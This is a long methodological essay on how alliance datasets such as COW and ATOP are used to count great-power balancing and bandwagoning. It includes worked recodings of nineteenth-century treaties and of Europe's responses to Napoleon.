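**Secrecy.** Both projects can include secret treaties once the texts become public, so their lists are more reliable for older periods. Small and Singer compared their knowledge of recent alliances to what the German Foreign Office knew in 1910, which was that Britain and France had some sort of understanding, but not what they had promised. They thought that secret commitments had since become rarer and that states registered most treaties with the United Nations. However, they cite a study that found a 23% gap between Canada's published treaty records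 and the Canadian treaties in the United Nations series. If Canada's records were that incomplete, other governments' were probably not much better.

### Three treaties coded in both

Three well-known treaties show how these differences affect a count. The COW codes below come from applying the 1969 rules, and later releases may code the treaties differently.

ATOP has two entries for the alliance between France and Russia. The two governments agreed to consult in August 1891 and promised to defend each other in December 1893. Both entries end in November 1917, after the Bolsheviks took power. Under the 1969 rules, the first agreement is an entente and the second is a defence pact, which replaces the entente in the calculations. A researcher who counts treaties in force in 1900 therefore finds two in ATOP and one in COW, although there was only one alignment.

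The promise of defence applied if Germany attacked either country or supported an ally's attack on it, which makes the alliance one of the clearest cases of balancing. Walt would count it because both governments feared Germany, and Waltz would count it if Germany and its allies were the stronger side in the 1890s.

In the Three Emperors' alliance of June 1881, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia promised to stay neutral if one of them went to war with a fourth great power. ATOP codes the treaty as neutrality and consultation, and under the 1969 rules it is a neutrality pact.

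The treaty counts as neither balancing nor bandwagoning, because no member promised to fight for another and it named no common enemy. Two years earlier, Germany and Austria-Hungary had signed a defence pact against Russia, and they kept it. Austria-Hungary was therefore balancing against Russia in one treaty while promising to stay neutral towards it in the other. A coder who counted every alliance with Germany, the strongest state on the continent, as bandwagoning would record both Russia and Austria-Hungary as bandwagoning.

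Bismarck wanted to keep Russia from allying with France. McCallion counts efforts to stop rivals from allying with each other as external balancing, so by his definition Germany was balancing against France by signing a treaty with Russia. This is a fair reading of Bismarck's policy, but a researcher could not infer it from either dataset.

Germany and the Soviet Union signed the *Treaty of Nonaggression Between Germany and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* on 23 August 1939. They promised not to attack each other, not to support a third power that was fighting the other, and to consult each other. By ATOP's definitions, this is a treaty of non-aggression, neutrality and consultation.

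The 1969 rules exclude the Nazi-Soviet pact, one of the most important alignments of the century, because it was signed so close to the war it helped to start and did not survive that war. Germany invaded Poland nine days after the signing and attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941. Gibler and Sarkees changed some of the original rules, so anyone using a later release needs to check whether it includes the pact.

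Under Waltz's rule, the pact's published text would count as neither balancing nor bandwagoning. But WW2DB's *Non-Aggression Pact Between Germany and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* includes the secret protocol that divided the Baltic region into German and Soviet spheres of influence and became public only after the war. With the protocol, the Soviet Union looks much more like a state siding with Germany for gain. A researcher working in 1940 would have had no document to support coding it that way. Even the protocol contains no promise to attack anyone, so a strict coder would not add ATOP's offence code.

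| Treaty | Under the 1969 COW rules | By ATOP's obligations | In the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and Russia, 1891 and 1893 | Entente, then defence pact | Consultation, then defence | Balancing against Germany |
| Three Emperors' alliance, 1881 | Neutrality pact | Neutrality and consultation | Neither |
| Germany and the Soviet Union, 1939 | Excluded | Non-aggression, neutrality and consultation | Neither by its public text; bandwagoning for profit if the coder includes the secret protocol |

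A researcher using COW would count one case of balancing and none of bandwagoning among these treaties. The same treaties could yield two cases of balancing and one of bandwagoning in ATOP, if the researcher counts both Franco-Russian agreements and treats the Soviet Union as having joined Germany for profit.

### What both lists leave out

Counts of alliance treaties miss states that cooperate on security without a treaty. Israel and the United States have worked closely together for decades, but ATOP lists no alliance between them as of 1991. Turney gives other examples, including the coalitions that fought Iraq in 1991 and 2003, so a count of treaties would omit Schweller's example of piling on in the Gulf War. ATOP does list Russia and China, but only for promises of non-aggression and consultation, which are weak evidence of how closely they cooperate against the United States.

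Some researchers measure diplomatic behaviour instead. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) compares an index of diplomatic cooperation with ATOP's record of treaties. The index follows changes in how governments treat each other, while a treaty stays on ATOP's list for as long as it is in force. The index can therefore show two allies cooperating less years before they cancel a treaty, but it is less useful for showing which of them would fight.

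The newer Defense Cooperation Agreement Dataset fills part of the gap. It covers agreements between pairs of states, signed from 1980 to 2010, on matters such as training, joint exercises, arms purchases and the exchange of military information. Most of these would not qualify as alliances, because they do not oblige either state to help the other in a war. They are good evidence that two armed forces work together, but weaker evidence of balancing, since a hedging state may sign one with each of two rivals.

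Neither list records internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own arms to counter a rival. COW publishes separate figures on military spending and personnel, but these do not show whom a state was arming against.

Neither dataset has a column for evidence of motives, such as the letter Hitler wrote to Mussolini on 25 August 1939 to explain the pact with Stalin. According to ibiblio's *Analytical List of Documents*, Hitler blamed Japan's refusal to conclude a general alliance and what he called unbearable provocations by Poland. The letter doesn't prove what Hitler wanted, since he was also trying to keep an ally on his side, but coders need this kind of evidence to judge motives.

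*Measuring and Assessing Latent Variation in Alliance Design and Objectives* (2019) argues that researchers who assume alliances differ only in how much their members promise are more at fault than COW's or ATOP's coding. Alliances also differ in their aims, which can change. The Organization of American States began partly to keep Soviet influence out of the Americas, but after the Cold War its members turned mainly to political and economic reform. A researcher who coded it only at its founding would still count its members as balancing against the Soviet Union after that state had dissolved.

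**Refusals and failures.** Turney cites Paul Poast's finding that 127 of 308 attempts to form an alliance before the Second World War (about 41%) ended without an agreement. Most datasets omit these attempts. In the late 1930s, for example, Britain, France and the Soviet Union tried to form an alliance against Germany but failed, partly because each doubted that the others would keep their promises. A researcher who looks only at treaties would find Stalin's pact with Hitler but miss his earlier negotiations with Britain and France.

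Poast's figure leaves out governments that never opened talks, so it covers only part of the denominator. But it helps separate states that tried to balance and could not find partners from states that did not try.

### Which list to use

ATOP is the better starting point for most counts of balancing and bandwagoning because it includes offensive and wartime treaties, and the treaty conditions it records help to identify whom an alliance was against. But a researcher should not count every treaty in it. In September 2018, for example, Russia exchanged promises of non-aggression with Belize and, three days later, with Dominica. A coder who treated every treaty with a stronger power as bandwagoning would wrongly count both small Caribbean states as having joined Russia's side.

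One remedy is to keep only alliances that promise military help. ATOP lists twelve Russian alliances in force at some time between 1850 and 1899, and only five of them make that promise. The filter removes an even larger share of recent alliances, as Turney reports that just 13.5% of new alliances since 1990 promise defence or offence. But it also removes the German-Soviet pact, so a researcher interested in bandwagoning should look through the excluded treaties by hand.

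COW is the better choice for checking or extending older studies that used it, and for questions about peacetime defence pacts, where its simple classes are an advantage. Researchers should be careful about treating those classes as a scale. A defence pact is a bigger commitment than an entente, but Small and Singer themselves thought ententes had become more serious than non-aggression pacts in the twentieth century. *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* recommends recording only whether an alliance exists. That is sensible for measuring how similar two states' foreign policies are, but it would discard information needed to count balancing.

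Neither list covers the wars against Napoleon, which ended in 1815. For those, a researcher can use Gibler (1998), *An extension of the correlates of war formal alliance data set, 1648--1815*. Gibler added the earlier alliances to two existing studies and found that they may have exaggerated the difference between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

Where both lists cover the period, the safest course is to run the count on each and publish both results. Leeds and colleagues did something similar when they introduced ATOP and reran Brian Lai and Dan Reiter's 2000 study of alliance formation. If balancing is 70% in one list and 45% in the other, the researcher can look up the treaties that make the difference and decide whether they belong in the count.

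## Turning treaties into counts of balancing and bandwagoning

Neither COW nor ATOP has a column for balancing. To turn a list of treaties into a count, a researcher must pick the state that others might balance against, measure how strong it was, decide which alliances opposed it, set a minimum size for a coalition, and choose a unit to count. Each step can change the result, even for one alliance in one year.

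### Finding the leading state

Many researchers rank states with COW's Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. The index has six components, and a state's score is the average of its shares of the world total in each:

CINC = (total population share + urban population share + iron and steel production share + energy consumption share + military spending share + military personnel share) ÷ 6

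Suppose a state has 10% of the world's people, 20% of city dwellers, 30% of iron and steel production, 25% of energy consumption, 15% of military spending and 8% of troops. The state's score is the average of these six shares, 18%.

Steel and energy make up a third of the CINC score, as much as military spending and troops together. The index has no component for warships, and it ignores distance. Frendem's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems* (2016), uses CINC for the European great powers from 1823 to 1913. He argues that its components fit that period well, though they don't fit every system of states. He rescales the scores so that the great powers' shares add up to 100% and growth in the United States or China doesn't change the European figures. For 1883, he gives Britain 34.4%, Germany 19.1%, France 18.0%, Russia 15.1%, Austria-Hungary 7.6% and Italy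 5.7%.

Britain was therefore far ahead of the others by CINC. It also had the largest navy, but Russia had the largest army. The largest army and the largest navy often belong to different states because geography affects which one a state needs more. An island state can rely on its navy and keep a fairly small army, while a state that borders several rivals by land needs soldiers first. Frendem argues that the threat continental powers pose to each other usually prevents them from investing heavily in navies as well.

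This choice can change how a researcher codes the defence pact that Germany and Austria-Hungary signed against Russia in 1879, which was still in force in 1883.

| How the researcher picks the leading state | Leading state in 1883 | Austria-Hungary's alliance with Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Army size | Russia | Balancing |
| CINC, continental powers only | Germany | Bandwagoning |
| CINC, all six great powers | Britain | Neither |
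| Naval strength | Britain | Neither |

The last two rows say "neither" because Britain was neither a member of the alliance nor its target.

### Deciding whom an alliance is against

The 1879 treaty names Russia, so a reader can identify its target. Most treaties are less explicit, and a researcher with hundreds of them may prefer a formula. Lauer's *Aliančné správanie štátov v teórii rovnováhy moci* (2017), a Slovak study of alliances in Europe and South America up to the Second World War, uses a formula to find each state's main threat in each year.

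Each of the other states in the region gets a threat score of up to 1. Half of the score is for power. The strongest state in the region gets 0.5, and the others get less in proportion to their CINC scores. The other half is for closeness. A shared border adds 0.25, and the distance between capitals adds between 0 for the furthest capital and 0.25 for the nearest. The state with the highest total is the main threat. Lauer leaves out intentions because he sees no agreed way to measure them.

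Lauer codes a state as bandwagoning if it allies with its main threat and as balancing if it allies with anyone else. If it does both, he codes the stronger commitment, and if the commitments are equal he records neither. He ignores treaties with several members if the main threat is one of them, and looks for other treaties instead.

Applied to Austria-Hungary in 1883 with Frendem's figures, this formula gives Germany 0.28 for power and Russia 0.22. Both get 0.25 for a shared border, but Berlin is much closer to Vienna than St Petersburg is. Britain gets the full 0.5 for power but nothing for a border, and London is further from Vienna than Berlin is. Germany therefore scores highest as a threat to Austria-Hungary. Taken by itself, the 1879 alliance would count as bandwagoning with Germany, although the two governments had promised to fight Russia together.

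Lauer checked his list of threats against historical research and found nothing that directly contradicted it. Listing Germany as a threat to Austria is plausible, because Prussia had defeated Austria in 1866. But the choice of threat determines whether an alliance counts as balancing or bandwagoning, so it should meet a higher standard than plausibility.

The other half of the rule is looser still, because it codes every alliance with a third state as balancing against the main threat. If France scored highest as the threat to Italy in 1866, Italy's alliance with Prussia would count as balancing against France, even though the two allies went to war with Austria. The rule cannot record an alliance for conquest. This matters because, according to *Dangerous balances, 1816–1989* (2002), great powers preparing to fight generally used alliances to restrain stronger third parties and to add weaker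 states' capabilities to their own. Only the first purpose clearly matches what most scholars mean by balancing.

A formula has the advantage of giving the same answer whoever applies it. A historian who reads the diplomatic papers will usually identify the target better, but another historian may disagree, and neither can easily do this for every state in every year. A sensible compromise would be to run the formula on every case, then read the treaties for a random sample to estimate how often it gets the target wrong.

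### The smallest coalition that counts, and the unit

Researchers who count coalitions must also decide how many great powers it takes to make one. In the 1890s, France and Russia promised to defend each other against Germany. Britain later cooperated with both in the Triple Entente, but Frendem leaves the Entente out because Britain made no commitment to defend them. A researcher who requires two great powers therefore finds a coalition against Germany from the 1890s, while one who requires three finds none until the war began in 1914.

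The unit matters even more for long-lasting alliances. The Triple Alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy began in 1882, and Frendem dates the Franco-Russian alliance from 1894. A researcher who follows both to the end of 1913 can count them in four ways:

| Unit | Triple Alliance | Franco-Russian alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties | 1 | 1 |
| States that joined | 3 | 2 |
| Pairs of allies | 3 | 1 |
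| Pairs of allies, counted once a year | 96 | 20 |

In the last row, the Triple Alliance has almost five times as much weight as its rival. Scholars call this unit the dyad-year (a dyad is a pair of states). It is popular because it produces large samples and includes pairs that did not ally.

Those samples contain less information than their size suggests, because governments do not choose their allies anew each year. Frendem's sample has 1,175 dyad-years, which he estimates contain only as much information as 628 independent observations. If great powers reconsidered their alliances every three years, as he thinks they typically did, the number falls to 392.

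*Correlates of political alignment* (Rudkevich 2014) counts every opportunity to intervene in an existing war, militarised dispute or sanctions campaign, instead of counting treaties. This includes the states that stayed out, and shows what governments did when support required sacrifices. The observations still aren't entirely independent, because Rudkevich finds that leaders reciprocate past support and opposition, and rarely change sides from one conflict to the next.

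### Balancing on land

Jack Levy and William Thompson compiled the longest record of great-power balancing. In a 2005 study, they examined whether the other great powers in Europe from 1495 onwards allied against the leading land power, which they identified by army size. They found that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony in Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers, as they later summarised in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007).

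The threshold of about a third of all military capabilities greatly affects how the result should be reported. Suppose that over 100 years, the leading state is below the threshold for 70 years and above it for 30. The other states form a coalition against it in 14 of the 70 years below the threshold and 18 of the 30 years above it. The rate is then 32% over the whole period, but 20% below the threshold and 60% above it.

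| Years counted | Years with a coalition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Leader below one third | 14 of 70 | 20% |
| Leader above one third | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| All years | 32 of 100 | 32% |

In this invented case, great powers usually do not balance against the leading state, but they usually do against one that might dominate the continent. Levy and Thompson's finding supports balance-of-power theory as a claim about states that might dominate the continent, which is closer to what most of the theory's defenders believe.

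Whether any state crosses the threshold depends on how a researcher measures power and which states they compare. In 1883, Britain had 34% of the six great powers' capabilities by CINC, just over a third. If we leave out Britain and rank only the continental powers, Germany leads with 29%, which is below the threshold. A researcher could therefore find either that Britain was above the threshold and nobody allied against it, or that no state was above the threshold.

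A researcher who sets the threshold after seeing which value best separates balancing from inaction needs to test it on other data. Frendem says he chose his thresholds on theoretical grounds, and he also reports results for other values so that readers can judge how much the results depend on his choice.

### Balancing at sea

In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) argue that balance-of-power theory applies to Europe and perhaps to some other continental systems, but not to the worldwide system of sea powers. They therefore see no puzzle in the lack of a coalition against the United States after the Cold War. It is a puzzle on a common reading of the theory, which holds that great powers nearly always balance against the strongest state in the system.

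One study of coalitions over the last five centuries identified leading sea powers by naval strength. It found that great powers balanced much less often in the global system than in Europe. As power at sea became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, the opposite of what a simple version of balance-of-power theory predicts. Great powers also formed more alliances with the leading sea power than against it, and those alliances were larger.

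Their explanation is that sea powers mainly want access to markets, while a dominant land power may want its neighbours' territory. A fleet can blockade a port and seize colonies, but it cannot occupy an inland capital such as Vienna. So a continental government has less to fear from the strongest sea power than from a neighbour with the strongest army, and may want the sea power's help against that neighbour.

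The land and sea counts partly describe the same alliances, so it would be a mistake to add them together. The North Atlantic Treaty, for example, joined eleven states to the leading sea power, the United States, against the leading land power in Europe, the Soviet Union. It counts as balancing on land and as siding with the leader at sea. It would also be a mistake to conclude from the sea count that states bandwagon at sea in Walt's sense. Many states allied with the leading sea power because they were more worried about a threat on land.

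Levy and Thompson's account also depends on treating the United States as a sea power. It is one, but it had also shown in Iraq that it could send an army across an ocean and overthrow a government. Someone who expected balancing could argue that this made it a land power too, wherever it sent troops. A defender of the account would have to reply that the United States did not want to annex other countries, which brings intentions back into an argument based on types of military power.

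Still, this is a better revision than most of those Vasquez complained about. Levy and Thompson derived a claim about sea powers in general, rather than just exempting the United States after it had failed to provoke a coalition. They tested the claim on earlier centuries, in which the great powers could have allied against the leading navy as readily as they allied against the leading army.

### The exchange with Blagden

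In 2011 David Blagden criticised the sea-power argument in *International Security*, the journal that had published it, and Levy and Thompson replied. They disagreed partly about internal balancing. A continental state that fears a navy can build warships or fortify its harbours instead of seeking an ally, and coastal defences may be a cheaper way to counter a fleet than an alliance. If so, a count of alliances will miss much of the balancing against sea powers and make them look less threatening than they were.

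The objection is a strong one against the claim that states seldom balance against sea powers, but it is much weaker against the claim Levy and Thompson tested, that states seldom *ally* against them, because building a fort is not forming an alliance.

There are also good reasons to hesitate before adding forts and ships to the count. An alliance often has an identifiable target, but coastal guns can be used against any hostile fleet, including a neighbour's. A study that counts internal balancing at sea would also have to count it on land, where France built fortresses along its German border after 1871 and the continental powers expanded their armies for decades. Adding all of this would raise the figures for both systems, so the gap between them might shrink, stay the same or grow. Finding out which would require measuring internal balancing in both systems by the same rule.

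A record of naval spending shows only that a state bought ships. If there is also evidence of which state the build-up was aimed at, it seems fair to count it as balancing. Such evidence exists for Germany's battleships before 1914, because the German government wrote its naval plans into law and justified them largely by reference to Britain.

The dispute was also about whether naval power or insularity (being separated from other great powers by water) explains why leading sea powers face few coalitions. A state with a powerful navy may seem less threatening because it prefers trade to territory, or because it would struggle to land and supply a large army. Frendem's work gives some support to the second reason. He argues that states separated by water can seldom project power onto each other without allies, so an offshore state will try to keep strong alliances from forming on the continent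 by promising support to some governments and threatening others.

To separate the two explanations, we need sea powers that were not islands, or islands without strong navies. The Dutch Republic is the obvious example of the first. It was one of the leading naval and trading powers of the seventeenth century, but it had a land frontier, and in 1670 England agreed to join France in attacking it. Its interest in markets did not protect it, which supports the insularity explanation. However, Charles II also wanted money and land, so England's decision was hardly a pure case of balancing.

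Britain and then the United States were each strong at sea and separated by water from the other great powers, so most later evidence adds to the sample without helping to choose between the two explanations. Their predictions would differ if the leading sea power were a continental state. Levy and Thompson's argument suggests that other states would still have little reason to ally against it if it mainly wanted markets, while the argument from insularity suggests that its neighbours would be worried.

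### Great powers since 1816

Sweeney and Fritz (2004) offer an interest-based explanation of great-power alliances in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*. On this kind of account, a government looks for partners that want the same things, and may end up on the stronger or the weaker side. A researcher who codes only relative power will then record bandwagoning when a state joins a strong partner that shares its aims, even if the state did not fear that partner or expect a share of the spoils.

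Their study begins in 1816, more than three centuries after Levy and Thompson's, which is reason enough to expect different results. Only two of the five drives for dominance that Waltz listed, those of Wilhelm II and Hitler, came after that date. If great powers balance mainly when one state comes close to dominating the continent, the later sample contains far fewer occasions for balancing.

No state was close to hegemony for most of the nineteenth century. In such periods, governments are freer to ally with whoever is useful, and a researcher who checks only which side was stronger will see many of those alliances as bandwagoning. So a study that finds interests behind most alliances since 1816 and one that finds balancing against near-hegemons since 1495 can both be right.

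The rules may also treat a single alliance differently. Suppose the leading state has 25% of all capabilities and joins a weaker state against a third state. A researcher who looks at who joined the stronger side would code the weaker state as bandwagoning, while one who counts only responses to states with more than a third of all capabilities would leave the alliance out. To compare two such studies properly, one would have to apply both rules to the same alliances, using only the years and leading states that both studies cover.

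### Predicting alliances from neighbours

Frendem rejects the assumption, which he attributes to neorealists, that a state faces only one important threat. His theory, which he calls Georealism, holds that a great power faces two kinds of threat: that some state will dominate the whole system, and that a neighbour will take its land or influence. Resisting a potential hegemon uses up resources and may push a hostile neighbour to ally with that hegemon. So he expects a great power to balance when doing so would not expose it to its neighbours. When balancing would expose it, he expects it to bandwagon, provided that bandwagoning is unlikely to bring about hegemony. If both choices are dangerous, he expects a mixture of the two.

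To predict who will ally with whom, he measures a state's security as its capabilities minus those of its neighbours. In 1883 Germany had 0.191 of the great powers' total capabilities, and its neighbours Austria-Hungary, France and Russia together had 0.407, so its security was −0.216. An alliance with Austria-Hungary removed a potential enemy and added its strength to Germany's, but also made Italy a neighbour. The pair's security was −0.121. Once Italy joined, the alliance's security was −0.007, so its capabilities nearly matched those of its neighbours.

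In the model, each continental power chooses the available alignment that gives it the most security. It joins or switches alliances only if the gain equals at least 10% of its own capabilities, and it never joins one that would hold more than half of all capabilities in the system. Britain stays out unless a continental alliance becomes too strong, a threshold Frendem usually sets at 55% of the capabilities of the four strongest continental powers. An alliance between Germany and Russia in 1883 would have had 57%, so Britain would have joined the other side. For that year the model predicts an alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy, with France and Russia each on their own, which matches the actual defence pacts.

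Frendem tests these predictions on the seven alliances he finds that promised military support in Europe. They include the Crimean War alliance and the Prusso-Italian alliance of 1866, two wartime alliances of the kind that COW's 1969 rules mostly left out. Great powers were allied in 175 of the 1,175 dyad-years, and the model correctly predicted 140 of them. Frendem puts the number expected by chance at 34.

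The chance figure of 34 is 19.4% of 175, so the model seems to have predicted alliances in about 19.4% of all dyad-years, or about 228 of them. That would mean about 88 of the predicted alliances did not exist.

| | Model predicted an alliance | Model predicted none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied | 140 | 35 | 175 |
| Not allied | about 88 | about 912 | 1,000 |

On these figures, the model was right about 90% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds because a forecaster who always predicted "no alliance" would have been right 85% of the time. The 140 alliances it predicted correctly are more impressive, since that forecaster would have missed them all.

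But those 140 successes are far from independent. Germany (or Prussia), Austria and Italy were allied with each other in 73% of their 197 dyad-years, or about 144 of the 175 allied dyad-years. A model that correctly predicts relations among these three states will do well even if it gets little else right. Frendem reran the test at intervals of three, five and ten years, and the predictions remained statistically significant. This addresses repetition over time, but it doesn't add any great powers or alliances to the sample. A harder test would apply the same rules and thresholds to another continent or century.

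Walt expected states to ally more with distant states than with their neighbours, on the principle that my neighbour's neighbour is my friend. Frendem's simpler comparisons show the reverse: neighbours were allied in 24% of their dyad-years, and other pairs in 12%. A neighbour is dangerous, so an alliance with it removes a danger as well as adding strength. If the neighbour was also strong, Lauer's formula would tend to code such an alliance as bandwagoning, although in Frendem's account a state may make it for the same reason that others balance, to be safer against everyone else.

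### Smaller states

Lauer designed his study to include the weaker states that most other studies leave out. He coded each state in each year but excluded Britain and Brazil, the strongest states in their regions. Neither had a stronger state to join, so every alliance they made would have counted as balancing. He found that as a state's power falls, so does its tendency to balance against its main threat. Distance, the number of available allies and the type of government also mattered, but often in different ways in Europe and South America.

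Less balancing by weak states doesn't by itself show that they bandwagon. Lauer analysed the two separately, and a state that signs no treaty gets a zero for both. Weak states could balance less because they hide more, as one would expect from Schroeder's history.

In *If You See a Bandwagon, Is It Really Too Late?*, a set of slides on doctoral research in progress, Carter (2015) used ATOP to code states as balancing against an aggressor, bandwagoning with it, or doing neither. She found only 31 cases of bandwagoning, between 1936 and 1999. Her main analysis had 83,107 observations.

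The 31 cases are about one in 2,700 observations, but an alliance was probably not a serious possibility in most of them. If it was a serious possibility in only 1,000 observations, the 31 cases would make up 3% of those.

The small number of cases also makes them hard to explain. Carter's results suggest that bandwagoning was more likely between states of similar strength, but the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 12 to 1,545. The direction of the effect is also surprising, because most scholars expect weak states to bandwagon with much stronger ones. Her examples may explain this. They include Algeria and Morocco, Ecuador and Peru, and Bolivia and Paraguay, all neighbours that have fought each other. ATOP counts a promise of non-aggression as an alliance, so some of the 31 cases may be rivals making peace. If so, bandwagoning was even rarer in her data than she reports.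 In a later journal article, *Revisiting the Bandwagoning Hypothesis* (2022), Carter examines why small states would join revisionist powers at the expense of their interest in the existing order.

Case studies of the present also find little bandwagoning. In *Bandwagoning in International Relations* (2024), Motin concludes that few of China's and Russia's neighbours have bandwagoned with either country. His cases are more recent than those in the statistical studies, and he can examine each government's situation in detail. But his finding does not show that the other neighbours are balancing, because many of them could be hedging.

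These results cannot be averaged into one rate of balancing because the studies count different things, and several do not produce a share.

| Study | What counts as balancing | Actors and period | Unit | Measure or data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and Thompson, on land | Allying against the leading land power | Great powers in Europe, from 1495 | Coalitions | Army size | Frequent against near-hegemons, but not against weaker leaders |
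| Levy and Thompson, at sea | Allying against the leading sea power | Great powers in the global system, last five centuries | Coalitions | Naval strength | Much rarer than in Europe; more alliances with the leader than against it |
| Frendem | No single code; predicts who allies with whom | European great powers, 1823–1913 | Pair of states in a year | CINC, COW and ATOP | 15% of pairs allied; 140 of 175 alliances predicted |
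| Lauer | Allying with a state other than the main threat | States in Europe and South America, to the Second World War | State in a year | CINC and COW | Weaker states balance less |
| Carter (2015) | Allying against an aggressor | States before, during and after the Cold War | Pair of states in a year | ATOP and COW | 31 cases of bandwagoning in a dataset of more than 83,000 observations |
| Motin | Case-by-case judgement | Neighbours of China and Russia today | State | Case studies | Bandwagoning rare |

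## A worked example: Europe's response to Napoleon coded under different rules

Studies of balancing usually differ in their cases, data and coding rules at once, so it is hard to tell which difference produced a result. The Napoleonic Wars are so well documented that a coder can keep one set of events and change only the rules.

Scholars also disagree about whether states balanced in these wars. Vasquez calls Napoleon the prime case in European history where balancing should have occurred. Realists such as Ludwig Dehio thought it did, but Schroeder found mostly hiding and bandwagoning.

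### Twenty decisions

This example codes the positions of Austria, Prussia, Russia and Britain at the outbreaks of war in 1805, 1806, 1809 and 1812, and in mid-October 1813. A state counts as against France if it was at war with France or about to be. It counts as with France if it had a military alliance with France that applied to the war. Otherwise it counts as neutral.

| | 1805 | 1806 | 1809 | 1812 | Autumn 1813 |
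|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Against | Neutral | Against | With | Against |
| Prussia | Neutral | Against | Neutral | With | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | With | Against | Against |
| Britain | Against | Against | Against | Against | Against |

This gives 14 decisions against France, three with it and three neutral, so 70% were against.

A coder could enter Prussia in any of the three columns by moving the coding date a few weeks. Prussia was neutral when war broke out in 1805. In November it promised to join the coalition if Napoleon rejected its mediation, but in December, after he had won at Austerlitz, it signed an alliance with him and received Hanover.

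Russia was Napoleon's ally in 1809 and declared war on Austria, but its army hardly fought. If we code conduct instead of treaties, Russia counts as neutral, and the count becomes 14, two and four. Prussia stayed out of the war, so its original code is right, although Whiteneck writes that it declared war on France that year. Coding Prussia by that claim would change the original count to 15, three and two.

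Two states could both oppose France without being allies. Britain and Prussia were formally at war with each other over Hanover when Prussia went to war with France in October 1806. Britain and Russia were still formally at war with each other when Napoleon invaded Russia in June 1812, and they made peace the following month.

The 70% figure is probably too high as a measure of how Europe usually responded, because all five dates fall in wars against France, when at least one state had to be fighting it. Britain also supplies five of the 14 decisions behind that figure, and without Britain the share falls to nine in 15, or 60%.

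Counting the years each state spent at war with France avoids having to pick dates. Whiteneck reports that between 1792 and 1815 Britain was at war with France for 22 years, Russia for 13½, Austria for 13 and Prussia for eight. Together, the four states were at war with France for about 61% of their combined 92 years, or 50% if Britain is excluded. The figure for Prussia looks too high, since the dates of its wars and peace treaties give a total of about five years.

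### Counting at the peace settlements

Under a different rule, the coder replaces the outbreaks of 1805, 1806 and 1809 with the settlements that ended the fighting in December 1805, July 1807 and October 1809, and leaves 1812 and 1813 unchanged.

In December 1805 Austria made peace with France, Prussia joined France, and Russia and Britain remained at war. At Tilsit in July 1807, Russia became France's ally and Prussia made peace, losing about half its territory, while Austria was already neutral. In October 1809 Austria made peace again, Prussia was still neutral, and Russia was still allied with France. Of these four powers, only Britain was still fighting France after the 1807 and 1809 settlements.

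The new total is ten against France, five with it and five neutral. Changing the date lowers the share against France from 70% to 50% overall, and from 60% to 33% among the three continental powers.

The settlements also make the definition of siding with France more important. Prussia in 1807 and Austria in 1809 had to join the Continental System, Napoleon's ban on trade with Britain. If a coder counts that as siding with France, the total becomes ten against France, eight with it and two neutral. In the original table, the same rule changes only Prussia's code for 1809.

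Both sets of dates bias the count, because coding at outbreaks records states just after they have decided to fight, and coding at settlements records them just after they have lost.

### Leaving out states that France attacked

Schroeder did not think fighting Napoleon was enough to count as balancing. Vasquez quotes him as saying that states "resisted because France kept on attacking them".

Taken literally, this rule changes the count very little. The 1812 decision drops out because France invaded Russia. The British, Austrian and Prussian decisions stay in, because Britain declared war in 1803, Austria struck first in 1805 and 1809 by invading Bavaria, and Prussia and Austria chose to enter the war in 1813. This leaves 13 of 19 decisions against France, or 68%.

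Prussia in 1806 is a harder case. It sent Napoleon an ultimatum, but Schroeder, whom Whiteneck quotes, thought the French army in Germany had forced Prussia to choose "between total dependence or fighting for its life". If the coder leaves out Prussia too, 12 of 18 decisions remain, or 67%.

A coder would have to leave out every decision to resist France by a state that had already lost land to France, or that France had already invaded in the same war, to get a much lower figure. That removes all the decisions against France by Austria and Prussia, and Russia's in 1812 and 1813. Of the 13 decisions that remain, seven (54%) are against France. If the coder keeps the seven excluded decisions in the denominator as something other than balancing, the share is 35%.

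The broad version goes too far because it excludes states like Austria, which had the clearest reason to balance. Austria had been at peace with France for more than three years when it began the war of 1809. Its earlier losses gave it good evidence that France was dangerous, and Walt's theory is about how states respond to such evidence.

### Adding Spain and the smaller German states

Spain was France's ally in 1805 and 1806. In 1808 Napoleon deposed its king, Ferdinand VII (Saylor Academy, *The European Powers During the Napoleonic Wars*), and made his own brother Joseph king. The Spaniards who rejected Joseph fought alongside Britain until the end of the war. If the coder counts them as Spain, Spain adds two decisions with France and three against it. If the coder counts Joseph's government as Spain, Spain also sided with France in 1809 and 1812.

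Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg were on France's side in 1805, 1806, 1809 and 1812. Bavaria changed sides in early October 1813, just before Napoleon's defeat at Leipzig, but Baden and Württemberg stayed with France until November.

Adding these four states gives 18 decisions against France, 19 with it and three neutral. The share against is now 45%, and siding with France has become the most common response. If the coder dates the last column to the end of November, the count is 20 against France and 17 with it.

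Listing more German states would change the result much more. The Confederation of the Rhine, Napoleon's league of German allies, had more than thirty members by 1809. If a coder enters thirty of them separately in both 1809 and 1812, instead of three, the share against France falls to 18 in 94, or 19%. But many were tiny principalities that could not have resisted alone.

| Rule | Against | With | Neutral | Share against | Choice that moved the count |
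|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four great powers, mainly at outbreaks | 14 | 3 | 3 | 70% | Starting point |
| Settlements replace the first three outbreaks | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% | Date |
| Leave out Russia in 1812 and Prussia in 1806 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 67% | Motive, narrowly defined |
| Leave out all resistance after invasion or loss of land | 7 | 3 | 3 | 54% | Motive, broadly defined |
| Add Spain, Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg | 18 | 19 | 3 | 45% | States included |

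### Why some scholars see little balancing

Schroeder's reading combines all three changes. He looked at what states did after French victories as well as before, discounted resistance that France had provoked, and included the smaller states. Vasquez's summary gives the collapse of the Second Coalition in late 1799 as an example of bandwagoning after a French success.

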